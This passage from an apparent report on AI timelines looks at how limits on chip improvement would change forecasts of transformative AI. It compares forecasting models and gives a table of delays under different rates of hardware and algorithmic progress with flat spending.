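| Cotra | Prices halve on a fixed schedule until they approach a ceiling | Directly delays the date when training is affordable |
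| Davidson | Research spending and AI make chips more efficient | Delays training and weakens the feedback loop |
| *GATE* | Research brings smaller gains as chips approach a ceiling | Slows growth even before chips reach the ceiling |
| Trend in task length | No separate input for chips | Appears only if the forecaster bends the trend |

### When chip limits matter

The long-run limits on silicon have little effect on forecasts of transformative AI arriving before about 2030. In the three years from the end of 2026, FLOP per dollar would rise 3.3-fold at Epoch AI's measured rate of 49% a year, and 1.7-fold at the superforecasters' rate. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers would make up this difference of about a factor of two in three or four months. A shortage of memory or electricity could delay them for longer, but neither is a limit on how far chips can improve.

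The situation changes if spending levels off before transformative AI arrives, as in Nesov's scenario. Suppose developers at that point still need 1,000 times more effective compute. With a fixed budget, the time required is

**years = ln 1,000 ÷ (ln h + ln a)**

where h is the yearly growth factor for FLOP per dollar and a is the factor for algorithms. The columns below show three rates of improvement in chips. The middle one, 18% a year, is the superforecasters' 4.1-year halving time.

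| Progress in algorithms | Chips improve 40% a year | Chips improve 18% a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 4.8 years | 5.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5× a year | 9.3 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| None | 21 years | 41 years | Never |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a complete halt in chip improvement delays the forecast arrival of transformative AI by only a year and a half. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, the delay is almost eight years. Without any algorithmic progress, the forecast depends entirely on chips.

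Threefold progress would probably be hard to sustain with flat budgets. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training many experimental models, and a fixed budget buys more experiments only if chips get cheaper. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* recommends more cautious forecasts of algorithmic progress because it may depend on hardware progress. A halt in chip improvement could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, moving a forecast down the table as well as to the right.

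Crox's conservative scenario comes close to this situation. Physical compute and algorithms each improve only 1.5-fold a year in the early 2030s, and AI can automate nearly all tasks in about 2036. To keep physical compute growing at that pace, developers need to raise spending by 11% a year if chips get 35% better each year, or by 50% a year if chips stop improving.
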